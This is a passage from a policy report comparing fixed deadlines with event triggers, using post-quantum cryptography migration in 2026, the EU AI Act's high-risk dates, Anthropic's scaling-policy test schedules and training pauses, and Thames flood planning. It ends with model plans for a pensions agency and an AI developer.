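| Other civilian systems with highly sensitive data or particular vulnerability | By 2030 | 2031 | M-26-15 |
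| Remaining civilian systems | 2035 | 2035 | M-26-15 |
| Covered federal contractors | End of 2030, if the rule becomes final | Depends on the rule | Rule that the order tells the council to propose |
| National security systems | Separate schedule | Separate schedule | CNSSP 15 and CNSA 2.0 |

News reports have confused these dates. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030, while *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it gave agencies until 2035 to finish. The order sets no date for finishing everything. The 2035 date comes from M-26-15, and agencies can still take until then for low-priority systems. Part of the confusion may come from the memorandum's opening objective, which repeats NSM-10's phrase about reducing as much quantum risk "as feasible" but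 changes the year from 2035 to 2030.

There is little evidence that the order was a response to the spring's research. Its text mentions the dangers of large quantum computers and harvested data, which officials had been warning about for years, but not the new estimates. According to HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, the memorandum's quick release indicates that officials had finished planning it by the time of the order, which gave them 90 days to issue it. The memorandum was also overdue, since NSM-10 had given OMB a year from the first standards to require upgrade plans, and that year ended in August 2025. The new research may have helped to get the dates approved, but some instruction of this kind was coming anyway.

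### November: an attack on the replacement

Until 30 November, the new evidence had concerned the old encryption. That day, Anthropic published results about the new kind, including a quantum method for attacking structured lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

A structured lattice follows a repeating algebraic pattern, so a few numbers can describe a large grid. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker might exploit the pattern. Until now, the most practical attacks have ignored the pattern and treated a structured lattice like any other (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), but Anthropic's method uses it.

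Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack's significance "asymptotic", which means the improvement appears as the problem becomes very large and may not exist at the sizes people use.

Let n be the size of each repeating block in the lattice. With the best earlier attacks, the number of steps grows exponentially with n. With the new one, for a fixed number of blocks, it grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is much slower. But a slower-growing cost can start from a much higher level. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²):

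| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 steps | 2^2,880 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 steps | 2^5,120 steps |

The new attack's advantage grows with block size, so it is far better at the largest size and far worse at the smallest. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of size 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks of that size, not by using bigger ones. CIRG estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack would actually need against the weakest versions of the two standards.

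This explains why the group still advised people to migrate. Google's circuit for breaking today's elliptic curves needs about 90 million of its most demanding operations, or roughly 2^26. An organisation that stayed with elliptic curves because of the lattice result would avoid an attack that no conceivable machine could carry out, but remain exposed to one that a machine might carry out within ten years.

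The result is still somewhat concerning. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will reach the sizes in use. Anthropic itself said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. But it found no better attack on the main lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better attack on unstructured lattices even with a quantum computer. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured systems, which are slower but give an attacker less to exploit.

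*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC told organisations to keep to the existing timelines. Neither the dates nor the standards changed. Ryan advised people who already use the new standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change is more likely to expose their data than this attack is.

### SIKE and the value of being able to change again

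Cryptographers had a much worse surprise in 2022 with SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key agreement that hid its secrets in maps between elliptic curves. It had unusually small keys, and the idea behind it had survived 11 years of public study. In July 2022, NIST kept it in the competition for further evaluation. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key from the smallest version in about an hour, using one core of an ordinary processor.

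Unlike the attack on SIKE, which anyone with a laptop could run against the recommended sizes, the present attack on ML-KEM could never be carried out. But SIKE shows how quickly opinion can change about a method that relies on new mathematics. A manufacturer that had replaced elliptic curves with SIKE alone in June 2022 would have made its device less secure, because elliptic curves could at least resist ordinary computers.

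A deadline can push people into this kind of mistake. If a government had ordered its agencies to finish by 2023, some would have had to choose among unfinished candidates, and SIKE's small keys would have been attractive for equipment with little memory. NSM-10 reduced the danger by directing agencies not to buy PQC for working systems until NIST had finished its standards. That rule delayed protection by two years, but the agencies avoided every candidate that failed in the meantime. Finished standards are safer than candidates but not permanent, so the plan also has to make the next replacement easier.

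One precaution is to use two methods at once. In a hybrid key exchange, a browser and a server agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine the two to produce the key for their conversation, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. In a hybrid signature, the signer produces two signatures and the recipient must check both.

When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they used a hybrid of SIKE and an elliptic-curve method. Anyone who recorded that traffic can now break the SIKE half with an ordinary computer, but would still have to break the elliptic-curve half, so the experiment put nobody's data at greater risk.

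The protection depends on how likely the two halves are to fail together. If each has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is only 0.25%. But a quantum computer would certainly break the elliptic curve, so against that threat the usual hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM. CIRG therefore encourages combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to standardise a wider choice of them even if some are less efficient. For signatures, agencies already have the SLH-DSA standard, which relies on hash functions instead of lattices but produces much larger signatures.

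Hybrids also add work. Vought allows agencies to use them but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and asks agencies to weigh the trade-offs carefully first. The second precaution, cryptographic agility, is useful whether or not an agency uses hybrids. It means building systems whose owners can change the algorithm without much disruption. For example, a program can read the name of its algorithm from a settings file, so an administrator can switch it without waiting for a new version of the software. M-26-15 requires agencies to make all their systems agile during the phases that end in 2030 and 2031.

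A deadline for using PQC should come with a requirement that the owner can replace the algorithm. Otherwise, an agency could comply by fixing ML-KEM permanently in its hardware, and would have to replace the hardware again if somebody found a practical attack on ML-KEM in 2033. If it had spent a little more on making the algorithm replaceable, it might need only a few months to switch.

### December: a warning without details

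On 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to PQC. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA, it added that these did not present an immediate and widespread threat. Late that day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own statement in support. Chan (2026), in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, called it a rare joint statement, and a cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was rare too. (Eddy (2026), in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, counts nine companies, but the statement had eight signatories.)

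The warning concerned a separate discovery, although many people assumed it was about the lattice results because it came two days after them. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC told reporters on 3 December that the undisclosed discovery concerned other algorithms, already in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He described the discovery as new and valid but would not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

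The NSA's technical guidance was less urgent in tone than its announcement. In it, the agency tells operators to inventory their cryptography, update the settings on their web connections, and set up new certificate authorities. They should then reissue certificates, re-sign software, update firmware, and isolate or closely watch equipment they cannot fix. Operators can change some settings at once, but they cannot issue new certificates until the new authorities exist. The full list will take months or years, as R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out. It is sensible to tell operators to begin immediately, but requiring them to finish at once would cause outages.

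Matishak and Martin report that the guidance also lets operators who cannot yet upgrade use larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged. In March, Stern had said that the NSA expected no major revisions to its list of algorithms during the transition, and that expectation still held after the most eventful week of the year.

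Officials gave so little detail that other people offered their own interpretations. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, told the public to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he then softened this, advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought that people were reading too much into the advisory and called the issue a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. A bank's security chief who followed both men on 2 December could have concluded either that staff had to start work immediately or that the matter could wait for discussion in January.

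### Which official dates moved

By 4 December, no official date had changed in response to the new warnings. Two dates had changed earlier in the year, one through the June order and the other when NIST published the final version of its transition report in October.

| Official date | At the start of 2026 | On 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian high-value assets and high-impact systems | As much risk reduction as feasible by 2035 | PQC for key establishment by end of 2030 and for signatures by end of 2031 |
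| Remaining US civilian systems | As much risk reduction as feasible by 2035 | Full migration by 2035, depending on risk and available products |
| New purchases for US national security systems | PQC from 1 January 2027 | No change |
| Mandatory use in US national security systems | End of 2031 | No change |
| NIST's approval of stronger older keys, such as 256-bit elliptic curves | Acceptable until the end of 2035, under the draft | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
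| UK milestones | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | No change |

The October change is likely to be the first to need revising. On 3 December, according to Soghoian, NIST said it would soon release a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms. It had published the final version of the existing timetable only five weeks before. NIST also told organisations to speed up their plans, starting with the most critical systems, but did not set a new target year, so agencies that want to comply have to guess how much faster to move.

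Britain kept its dates but spoke about them more firmly. Whitehouse said some people thought the timelines were more optional than the NCSC had intended, and that "These aren't optional." The timelines are still guidance, though, and no new penalty came with the remark. The NCSC used the American warning to urge action in line with its existing timetable, while its chief executive, Richard Horne, still recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

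That is a reasonable way to respond to a vague warning. Setting a new date requires an estimate of how much sooner the danger might arrive, and the officials had either none or none they could publish. If the NCSC had moved the 2035 date to 2032 on 3 December, operators would have had to rewrite their budgets for a reason nobody could explain to them. But people will go on planning around the old date, and the more serious the secret evidence is, the worse that is.

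### A trigger nobody had written down

The June order was an example of a calendar mandate working as it should, though slowly. Officials replaced a vague goal with firm dates, applied them only to the most important systems and gave more than four years' notice. Agencies did not have to interpret the new research themselves, whatever part it played in the order.

The December case is harder to classify because it combined an unwritten trigger with fixed dates. A discovery prompted officials to act, as a trigger would, but no published rule had specified which discoveries would count or what agencies would then have to do. The NSA asked for faster progress towards dates that already existed.

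The lack of a written rule had one large advantage, which was that officials were free to respond to a threat nobody had listed in advance, as Anthropic was when it withheld a model because of its hacking skills. Nothing that happened in 2026 would have set off a trigger based on factoring records, because the March papers were calculations and the December findings came from AI models. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit elliptic curves, any trigger based only on quantum computers would not have covered the danger.

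A trigger based on the ratio of qubits needed to qubits demonstrated could have gone off in March. Even then, an organisation that started from nothing and needed eight years would finish in 2034. On Shaw's curves, the chance of a CRQC arriving before then is 19% to 39%.

The disadvantage was that nobody could prepare for it, as when the government made Anthropic withdraw its models in June. A company reading the NSA's advisory could not tell whether to bring its plans forward by three months or three years, or whether the discovery was serious or the agency was using it to hurry people who were already behind. A written rule could have set the response in advance without naming every possible discovery. For example, it might have required agencies to stop using an approved algorithm in new systems within 90 days of the NSA judging it weaker than its stated strength, and to submit a revised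 schedule within 180. The evidence could still have been secret, but everyone would have known what the announcement meant.

### What the dates had already made possible

When the warning came, US agencies should already have had most of what they needed to respond. They had been listing their vulnerable systems every year since 2023. NIST had finished its standards more than two years earlier, after ten years of testing candidates. Each agency should have named a migration lead in July and submitted a plan in October. As the R Street Institute observes, any agency that needed the NSA to tell it in December 2026 to start an inventory had ignored both the June order and OMB's instructions.

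A pure trigger would have left much of this undone. The lists and plans might not have taken long to produce, but nobody could have compressed ten years of public testing. Without standards, people warned in December could only have moved to larger versions of the old algorithms, or to candidates that might fail as SIKE did. Suppliers would also have had little reason to build products. The purchasing rule for national security systems takes effect 30 days after the advisory, but companies that want those sales have had since 2022 to prepare.

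Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of Britain's internet traffic. This is consistent with the earlier finding that about four in ten websites support it, because the largest sites carry most of the traffic. Much of this progress came from a few companies that upgraded popular browsers, servers and messaging apps years before any official deadline applied to them. They were worried about harvested data and could update their software easily. A deadline matters more for a water company's control equipment, whose maker has no such reason to hurry.

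Supply also remained a problem after the dates were set. Federal agencies generally need cryptographic products that have passed a government testing programme. As of September, only 16 post-quantum implementations had the current certification, according to the R Street Institute, which sees no sign of the testing speeding up. The June order gives NIST until 19 December to revise the process. If agencies all try to migrate faster before testing improves, many will compete for the same few products.

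The dates may also have put the work in the wrong order for the new threat. Agencies have a year longer to replace signatures than key establishment, which would be a mistake if an ordinary computer could soon forge signatures. If such an attack became practical in 2028, an agency exactly on schedule would have forgeable signatures on its most important systems for up to three more years. The post-quantum methods used in 70% of British traffic would not help either, because they keep conversations secret, and that traffic still mostly relies on older signatures to establish who is talking.

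For an organisation that has already started migrating, new evidence mainly affects how much it should pay to finish sooner. Suppose being late would cost ten times as much as the migration, and the threat has a 4% chance of arriving each year. Finishing a year earlier then avoids an expected loss equal to 40% of the migration budget. If a warning raises the estimated yearly chance to 8%, the avoided loss rises to 80%. The organisation could reasonably spend up to that amount, minus the likely cost of outages caused by rushing, on extra engineers or on retiring equipment early. It cannot do this calculation if the warning doesn't indicate how much the risk has risen.

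## Combining dates and triggers in one plan

Planners can write both dates and signals into a plan in advance, rather than improvising when a warning comes, as officials did in December 2026. Lawmakers, AI developers and flood engineers have each combined the two differently.

### A condition with a final date: the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage risks, check data quality and provide for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. As that date approached, companies worried that there were too few standards and technical guidelines to show them how to comply, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

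In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger with a long-stop date in its Digital Omnibus package. Stand-alone systems would have to comply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Systems inside products that already have their own safety laws would have twelve months from the confirmation, with a final deadline of 2 August 2028. As in NSM-10's conditional clauses, the trigger was tied to the remedy rather than the threat.

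Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the condition and kept the two final dates, as FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines* reported during the negotiations. Parliament backed fixed dates with 569 votes. The aim was legal certainty and enough time to prepare guidance for businesses, according to Hyperight's *EU’s “Digital Omnibus” Passes*. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, explains that lawmakers gave this part of the package priority because the original date was so close. The amendments were in force by 29 July, four days before the original date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

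The condition could only have made the duties apply earlier. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards were ready, stand-alone systems would have had to comply in July, five months before the final date. After 2 June 2027, a confirmation would have made no difference to them. By dropping the condition, lawmakers gave up the chance of protection a few months earlier, but every company knew its date well over a year ahead instead of possibly getting six months' notice. It also meant nobody would have to argue about whether the standards were good enough to start the six-month notice period.

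But fixed dates do not solve the original problem. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will again have to comply without them or ask for more time, and lawmakers have already agreed to one postponement. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

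A long-stop date is more valuable when the condition concerns a threat that people might fail to detect, such as a secret CRQC, than when it concerns the planner's own actions. The Commission, for example, would have known whether it had confirmed the standards.

### Dated tests for a capability trigger

A capability trigger works only if somebody tests for the capability often enough. Anthropic's earlier policies therefore scheduled these tests based partly on the calendar and partly on growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods).

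| Version of the policy | When Anthropic had to test or report |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After every fourfold growth in effective compute, even partway through training, and every three months |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | After fourfold growth, or once six months' worth of improvements made after training had built up |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of some new models |

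Each condition can prompt a test before the other would. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, but would grow 81-fold at twice the rate of progress. At the normal rate, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit in version 2.0 would come first. At the doubled rate, fourfold growth takes less than four months, so the growth condition would come first. With only the six-month limit, the company could have gone six months without a test at the doubled rate while effective compute grew ninefold.

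Even a short test schedule can be hard to keep. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit, because its staff were improving how they drew out the model's abilities. It lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. This was reasonable at the time, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous skill, but it doubled the time a model could improve unnoticed.

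The new wording also caused a dispute. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, argued that this was weaker than a plain promise to carry out a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied in the comments that they did not understand the objection. A drafter can avoid this kind of argument by writing the interval into the duty.

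The current policy has no numerical growth condition. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For models it uses only internally, the deadline is 30 days after it determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. The deadline depends on the company's own finding, so the company delays it if it is slow or reluctant to make one. If the 30 days started when staff first used the model, outsiders with access to the company's records could check the start date.

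### Working back from the height of the sea

London's flood planners can directly measure the threat they face, a rising sea. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that has protected the city since 1982, will eventually be too low, but nobody knows when because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Building a barrier also takes a long time, and the current one began working 29 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it.

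In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the rest of the century. For each major work, the planners estimate when the present defences will reach their limit and subtract the lead time to get the date for a decision. The agency tracks ten indicators and moves the dates if the evidence changes:

- Sea level, the height of storm surges and peak river flows.
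- The condition of the flood defences and how often the barriers close.
- Development on the floodplain, planning decisions and public attitudes to flood risk.
- Erosion and the area of tidal habitat.

Suppose the defences can cope with another 40 cm of sea level rise and a replacement takes 30 years. If the sea rises 5 mm a year, it will reach the limit in 80 years, so work must start in 50 years, when the sea has risen 25 cm. If it rises 10 mm a year, work must start in only ten years, after a rise of 10 cm. The level that should trigger the work therefore depends on the rate:

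trigger level = limit − (yearly rise × lead time)

A trigger fixed at 25 cm would look cautious but come 15 years too late if the sea rose at the faster rate.

The main dated decision in the plan is how to upgrade or replace the Barrier, and the government should make it by 2040. The new defences should be working by 2070, which allows 30 years to design, fund and build them. The dates for other works have already moved. When the Environment Agency updated the plan in 2023, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upriver of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

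Using several indicators helps because any one of them can mislead. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than usual, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. A rule based only on closures might have triggered a multibillion-pound project because of one wet winter.

This method works better for sea-level rise than for quantum computers or AI. Tide gauges are public, nobody can hide a rise in sea level, and the sea is very unlikely to rise by half a metre in one year. By contrast, a single paper can show that an attacker needs only a small fraction of the qubits previously estimated. Planners facing such a threat need a much larger safety margin, or have to start slow work without waiting for an indicator.

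### Anthropic's three measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei described several limits that Anthropic had placed on its own work. Three of them combine dates and conditions in different ways:

| Measure | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining the next model | A decision that the next generation needs better security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
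| Wait before using a new model to improve future models' capabilities | Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" | 14 days pass |
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Anthropic finds that its misuse filters are not good enough for more capable models | The filters improve enough |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which produces most of a model's abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the essay in which Amodei says the delay is meant to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. He adds that no incident prompted it.

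The date in this measure is the earliest the company may start, so the safety staff have at least six weeks, and the company must wait even if they finish sooner. If they have not finished by January, the condition allows a longer delay. But Johnson quotes the condition only as whether "we are" satisfied with progress, so the company will judge its own work. If the company listed the security improvements that must be in place, an embedded evaluator could check the decision.

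The 14-day wait starts with an event and then runs for a fixed time. Amodei presents it as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

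The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects of all three waiting times. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, its median estimates are:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI increasingly speeds up its own development | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
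| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, for every improvement in a model | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The pretraining delay achieves so little by this measure because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still test new methods at a smaller scale and use what they learn in the next large training run. The 14-day wait repeats with each new AI model, so its effects add up. Lifland warns that the estimates for the longest wait are highly uncertain, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

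Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since Anthropic may lose a noticeable part of its lead while the date when the public faces a dangerous model hardly changes. The delay's stated purpose was to prepare safeguards, not to postpone capabilities. If the security team needed six more weeks to protect the new weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if no capability arrived later as a result.

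It is harder to tell whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Other commenters thought this unlikely, partly because Anthropic was also making changes that took substantial effort. According to Nolan, it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Those moves are better evidence of effort than the dates are, since a developer can wait six weeks without doing any extra work.

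Lifland and Amodei also disagree about which limits the law should impose. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers blocking training or deployment until the matching safeguards exist, because this rewards companies for building them. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He argues that disputes over which models to block seem unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. A cap does not require anyone to decide what a model can do, but it slows work that may be harmless.

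### A model plan for an eight-year migration

Suppose that an invented pensions agency must move all its systems to PQC, starting in January 2027, and that no law sets it an earlier deadline. Its members' records must stay secret for decades. The website is easy to update, but replacing the payment equipment in its branch offices will take eight years. Its plan could set these dates:

| Finish by | Work |
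|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | List every use of vulnerable cryptography, test PQC on two systems, and stop buying equipment whose algorithms the agency cannot change |
| 31 December 2028 | Use post-quantum key agreement on every connection that carries members' records |
| 31 December 2030 | Use post-quantum signatures for software updates and staff logins |
| 31 December 2032 | Replace half of the old payment equipment |
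| 31 December 2034 | Replace the rest and switch off the old algorithms |

The work due by June 2027 is cheap and will be useful whenever the threat arrives. Members' records come next because adversaries can already copy them. The agency also starts ordering payment equipment in 2027 because that job takes the full eight years.

Named signals can bring the dates forward:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
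| The national cyber agency tells organisations to speed up, or finds an algorithm weaker than its stated strength | Publish a revised schedule within 180 days, and stop using any named algorithm in new systems within 90 |
| A published attack needs fewer than five times as many physical qubits as the largest fault-tolerant experiment on the same type of hardware | Cut the time left before each unfinished milestone by a quarter |
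| A laboratory runs 200 logical qubits together for a million operations, with at most ten physical qubits for each | Cut the time left by a quarter if the agency has not already done so, and put the remaining old equipment behind protective gateways within a year |
| Cryptographers publish a practical attack on one of the new algorithms | Change the algorithm and keep the dates |

The ratio in the second row is about 20 for neutral atoms, so this signal has not yet occurred. Another agency could reasonably choose different numbers for the table. An agency sets them in advance to settle the argument before anyone has to pay for the response.

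In the earlier failure model, a signal hardly helped with an eight-year job, because it almost never came eight years ahead. A signal helps more once the work is under way, because the agency then only has to speed up what remains. With the same assumptions (a 5% yearly chance of arrival and warnings that average three years), a plan that starts now and ignores signals has a 33% chance of finishing too late. That chance falls to 30% if the agency can cut the remaining time by a quarter when a signal comes, and to 25% if it can cut the remaining time by half.

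The agency needs money and suppliers ready in advance to make those cuts. The plan should set aside a reserve and include options in the equipment contracts, so that the agency can order early at an agreed price. Otherwise it will have to compete with every other organisation that reacts to the same news.

The dates may move later only if no supplier sells a suitable product that has passed the required security tests, a trial shows that the change would interrupt pension payments, or the threat has become much less likely. For the last condition, the plan could require the high estimate in the yearly expert survey to stay below a 4% chance of a CRQC within ten years, for two years running. That threshold matches the earlier cost calculation, in which the work stopped being worthwhile at a chance of about 0.4% a year. The survey's latest figure is 49%, so the agency is unlikely to use this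 exception soon.

Each postponement can last at most 12 months. As with the payment-card extension, any office that gets extra time must have a written migration plan, and all new equipment must still comply. The absence of a signal is never a reason to postpone, since secret progress would produce no signal either.

The chief information officer owns the plan and controls the reserve. Every January and July, the officer checks the signals and publishes the results, along with progress against the milestones. An outside auditor can also declare that a signal has occurred, without the officer's agreement. This makes false alarms more likely, but the officer may be reluctant to declare a signal when the budget is tight.

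### A shorter plan for an AI developer

An AI developer can use the same structure, but it can also stop. Suppose it expects to need three years to protect its weights from theft by foreign states, and six months to build good filters against misuse.

The plan should give the slow security work fixed yearly milestones. The last, at the end of 2029, is the long-stop date and applies regardless of the capability test results. If the developer misses a milestone, it may not start pretraining a larger model until it catches up. Anthropic's roadmap goals have no such consequence if missed.

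The developer should test for weapons skills every two months and before staff first use any model that is clearly more capable than the last. If it can no longer rule out that a model could coach an amateur, it may not release that model until an outside red team has tried and failed to get past the filters. If a model crosses the threshold for the developer's strongest planned security before that security is finished, the developer must stop training and move the weights into isolated storage. No one may use a new frontier model to develop its successor until a fixed number of days has passed, so that the testers have time to finish.

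A developer should relax its dates and thresholds only for models it has not begun to train, and only after an outside evaluator has published an opinion on the evidence. An executive whose pay does not depend on sales should be responsible for the plan, review it every three months, and have the power to stop a training run. If the developer decides to continue because a rival has not stopped, it should tell the government and the public that it has broken its own limit.

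### What combining costs

Plans with several conditions are easy to misread. Johnson reported Anthropic's measures as a six-week delay to the model's public release, but the six weeks applied to pretraining, and the release pause had no end date. A customer who read only the article might have expected a new model in January. The pensions agency's staff could similarly confuse which signal moves which date. A planner should add a signal only if it would change what somebody does.

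Each extra signal also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each of the agency's four signals has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in any year, independently of the others. Over eight years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. The agency should therefore expect one and choose responses it would not greatly regret. Publishing a new schedule after a false alarm wastes some staff time, whereas scrapping all the old equipment at once could waste years of its useful life and interrupt payments.

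People will also dispute the signals, especially if the response is expensive. A laboratory may announce 200 logical qubits without publishing their error rates, or a developer may say its new model does not "advance the frontier". The plan can reduce these disputes by naming who decides, how long they have, and what happens if they cannot agree. If the deciders cannot agree, the pensions agency should act, because finishing early costs less than a breach. For a response as costly as halting all of a developer's research, the plan could instead require a short pause while an outside panel decides.

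Finally, managers may treat the latest permitted date as the date to start. In the EU, a company that prepared for August 2026 spent its money 16 months before it had to, while one that ignored the deadline lost nothing by waiting. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for stand-alone systems did not change, so the early work was not wasted. But the postponement may encourage both companies to wait the next time the EU sets a deadline. A plan can discourage waiting by setting milestones well before the final date and withholding money from departments that miss them. The pensions agency's June 2027 inventory serves partly as such a milestone, because a department that cannot list its systems by then is unlikely to replace them by 2034.
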